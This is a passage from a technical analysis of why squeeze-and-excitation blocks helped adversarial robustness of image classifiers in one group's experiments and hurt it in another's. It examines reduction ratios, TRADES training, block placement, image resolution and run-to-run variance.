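weights. The reported increase is 31 million, so the effective ratio is 16, the same as the stated one.

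Huang's group also tried SE directly after the 3×3 convolution, where Peng's group put it on ImageNet. If the hidden layer had a sixteenth as many units as there are gated channels, this would add

11 · 2 · (256² + 512² + 1,024²) / 16 ≈ 1.9 million

weights. The reported increase is 8 million. Dividing the block's output channels by 16 instead gives hidden widths of 64, 128 and 256, or a quarter of the gated channels, and adds about 7.6 million weights. That fits the reported total once rounding is allowed for, so the effective ratio in this design is probably 4.

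In Peng's WRNs, r should be close to the effective ratio because basic blocks don't narrow their channels. The parameter count of the largest redesigned WRN is consistent with this. Its published depths and widths imply about 260 million parameters without SE, and an effective ratio of 4 adds 7.3 million, which gives the reported 267 million.

All of these ratios are inferred from parameter totals. The README for Peng and colleagues' code doesn't specify which channel count r divides. Both groups have published their code, so readers could check the estimates against the SE layer definitions.

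The table compares the changes that SE made, in percentage points. The attack is PGD-10 with a limit of 4/255 on ImageNet and PGD-20 with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Stated r | Estimated effective ratio | Change in clean accuracy | Change under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng's ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4 | 1 in most blocks | +1.78 | +2.05 |
| Peng's WRN-22-10, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 4 | +2.93 | +0.88 |
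| Peng's WRN-22-10, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 16 | +1.15 | +0.40 |
| Huang's network, SE after the 3×3 convolution | 16 | 4 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Huang's network, plain SE | 16 | 16 | −0.91 | −0.62 |

In both CIFAR-10 networks, the lower effective ratio gave the better result, by 0.48 points in Peng's and 0.23 points in Huang's, though Huang's comparison also changed the position of the SE block. But at the same effective ratio, the two groups' results differ by 1.0 to 1.3 points, so the ratio may matter a little, but something else accounts for most of the disagreement.

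The number of hidden units in the SE blocks doesn't explain the different results either. Huang's blocks have 64, 128 and 256 hidden units in the three stages, which puts them between r = 2 and r = 4 in Peng's sweep, the range where SE helped most.

### Mostly a difference in clean accuracy

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy changes what needs explaining. The next table gives this ratio, in percent, for the main comparisons.

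| Network and attack | Without SE | With SE |
|---|---|---|
| Peng's WRN-22-10, r = 4, AutoAttack | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| Huang's network, plain SE, PGD-20 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Pang's ResNet-18 and SENet-18, current-batch normalization, AutoAttack | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Peng's ResNet-50 on ImageNet, PGD-10 | 54.6 | 56.4 |
| Peng's parameter-matched network on ImageNet, PGD-10 | 60.2 | 60.5 |

The only improvement of more than half a point is for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where capacity wasn't matched. Much of SE's effect in these studies, good or bad, is therefore on classification in general.

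The sweep fits this reading. Clean accuracy varies by four points across the six ratios, and AutoAttack accuracy by only 1.7. The narrow SE blocks at r = 32 and r = 64 lowered clean and AutoAttack accuracy by almost equal amounts, so boundary error, the share of images classified correctly when clean but incorrectly under attack, stayed within 0.03 points of the plain network's.

At r = 4, SE raised clean accuracy to 86.75%, above the 86.26% that Peng's group reports for a plain WRN with ten times as many parameters. But the larger network had higher AutoAttack accuracy, 50.19% compared with 49.13%. On CIFAR-10, SE's gain in robust accuracy was about a quarter of its gain in clean accuracy. In the matched ImageNet comparison, the fraction was more than two thirds, though that comparison used PGD-10 and a smaller perturbation limit.

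A small fall in the ratio of robust to clean accuracy may only reflect the harder images that a better classifier also gets right. This is a less convincing explanation for larger falls, such as those in the two public pairs of ImageNet ResNets, which Peng's group didn't train. Under AutoAttack, their ratios fell from 53.6% to 50.3% and from 59.0% to 52.3%. The SE networks in these pairs probably use a reduction ratio of 16, but this only weakly supports Peng's explanation, because SE raised their clean accuracy, whereas high reduction ratios in the sweep did harm by lowering it.

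The narrower question for the two CIFAR-10 studies is why SE made Peng's network a better classifier under adversarial training and Huang's a worse one.

### Training method

Peng's sweep used standard adversarial training, while Huang and colleagues used TRADES, which limits clean accuracy by penalizing changed predictions. Neither group tested plain SE with both methods, but both groups did test complete redesigns that way, and most of these gained less with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

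| Redesigned network and its plain counterpart | Measure | Gain, standard training | Gain, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng, WRN-22-10 | AutoAttack | 2.92 | 0.65 |
| Peng, WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack | 3.51 | 0.31 |
| Peng, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 0.97 | 1.32 |
| Huang, smallest redesign and WRN-28-10 | PGD-20 | 5.18 | 2.84 |
| Huang, largest redesign and WRN-70-16 | PGD-20 | 4.89 | 3.48 |

The benefits of the redesigned architecture and TRADES seem to overlap. Switching from standard training to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.7 points for the plain WRN-22-10 but by only 0.4 for the redesigned version. The exception is ResNet-50, where TRADES gave the plain network no advantage to begin with.

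If SE behaves like these redesigns, TRADES could remove most of the 0.75 points that SE added in the sweep. Turning that gain into a loss would require a further effect. For example, a network trained with TRADES may lose some clean accuracy in keeping its gates stable. The redesigns also changed depth, width and other components, so they are only indirect evidence about SE.

The groups' results for plain networks don't suggest that one group trained its models better. A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES reached 55.7% accuracy under PGD-20 in Peng's tests and 55.9% in Huang's. Under AutoAttack, it reached 51.8% and 51.7%, respectively.

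### Network size and block design

Huang's network has ten times as many parameters as the WRN-22-10 and 33 residual blocks instead of nine. Small harms at each gate could add up over more blocks, and a very large network may gain less from a module that helps it fit the data. SE made no clear difference in Pang's small SENet-18, a result that neither fits neatly into a trend with size nor contradicts one.

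Large, deep networks with plain SE can still be robust. Peng's largest CIFAR-10 redesign has 267 million parameters and an SE block in each of its 71 residual blocks. With standard adversarial training, it was 1.9 points more accurate under AutoAttack than a plain WRN of the same size, though the gain might have been larger without SE. Huang's group tested residual SE over a wide range of sizes but plain SE only in the largest network, so no result shows whether the harm grows with size.

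Bottleneck blocks alone can't explain the difference, because SE helped in ResNet-50's bottleneck blocks on ImageNet. The order of operations inside the block might matter more. In PyTorch's RegNet code, the SE block receives the features after batch normalization and ReLU, so each channel's average reflects how strongly a filter responded. In Huang's pre-activation blocks, SE receives the raw output of a convolution, where positive and negative values can cancel, so a strong but mixed response could have an average near zero. However, standard WRNs also apply normalization and ReLU before each convolution, and SE helped in Peng's WRNs.

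The position of the SE block may explain part of the loss in Huang's network. SE gates start near 0.5, so they roughly halve the activations at first. When SE follows the 3×3 convolution in a pre-activation block, batch normalization comes next and cancels this scaling. When SE is at the end of the block, the skip connection adds the input to the scaled output with no normalization in between. Consistent with this explanation, SE lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points in the first position and 0.9 points in the second. But SE also lowered PGD-20 accuracy by 0.4 points in the first position, so the initial scaling probably isn't the only problem.

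### Data and image resolution

Peng's ImageNet networks had about 20 parameters per training image and were trained on each image 15 times, while Huang's CIFAR-10 network had about 5,300 parameters per image and was trained on each one 100 times. On ImageNet, lower training loss was associated with higher robustness, so a module that helps the network fit the training set should improve both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fitting the training set more closely may cause robust overfitting.

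Robust overfitting could explain why so little of SE's clean gain in the sweep carried over to robust accuracy, especially since Peng doesn't state whether the results come from the best epoch or the last. It explains Huang's result poorly, because robust overfitting usually lowers robust accuracy while clean accuracy holds steady, as in Bai's plain ResNet-18. Huang's network lost clean accuracy, and the ratio of robust to clean accuracy didn't change.

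Results with more data also give little support to the idea that overfitting determines whether architectural changes help. When Peng's group added a million generated images to CIFAR-10, their complete redesign of WRN-28-10 gained 3.45 points under AutoAttack, compared with 3.51 points without the extra images. No one has run this comparison for SE alone.

The datasets also differ in resolution, but in the last stage, where the gates differ most between classes, the CIFAR-10 network has slightly more positions than the ImageNet network. The number of positions could matter because the squeeze averages each channel over all of them, and an average over more positions might be harder for an attacker to move. ResNet-50 shrinks its features quickly, so its four stages average over 3,136, 784, 196 and 49 positions on ImageNet, while a three-stage WRN averages over 1,024, 256 and 64 on CIFAR-10.

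Image resolution can change the effect of components other than SE. Huang and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet images and found that bigger filters began to help noticeably at 128×128 pixels, especially on Tiny ImageNet. However, robust accuracy was consistently lower than at smaller sizes. Enlarging an image also adds no detail. Repeating the test with and without SE would show whether resolution changes the effect of the gates too.

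### How much could be chance?

The sweep has no repeated runs, but Huang's group measured a standard deviation of 0.36 points under PGD-20 for a comparable network, a WRN-28-10 with standard adversarial training. If each result in the sweep comes from one run with similar variation, the difference between two networks has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The 0.40-point gain at r = 16 could then easily be due to chance, and the 0.88-point gain at r = 4 is uncertain. The 2.1-point drop from r = 4 to r = 64 is about four standard errors, so very narrow hidden layers probably do cause harm.

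At an effective ratio of 16, the groups' PGD-20 results for SE differ by 1.0 point, or about two standard errors, so chance could explain much of the difference in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Chance is much less likely to explain the difference in clean accuracy, which is 2.1 points, because Huang's group reports standard deviations below 0.25 for its TRADES-trained WRNs on CIFAR-10.

A small experiment could separate the two leading explanations by training the WRN-22-10 with TRADES, with and without SE at r = 16, and repeating each run at least three times. If SE lowered clean accuracy there, the training method would be the likely cause. If SE still raised it, the next step would be to train Huang's much larger network with standard adversarial training, again with and without SE.
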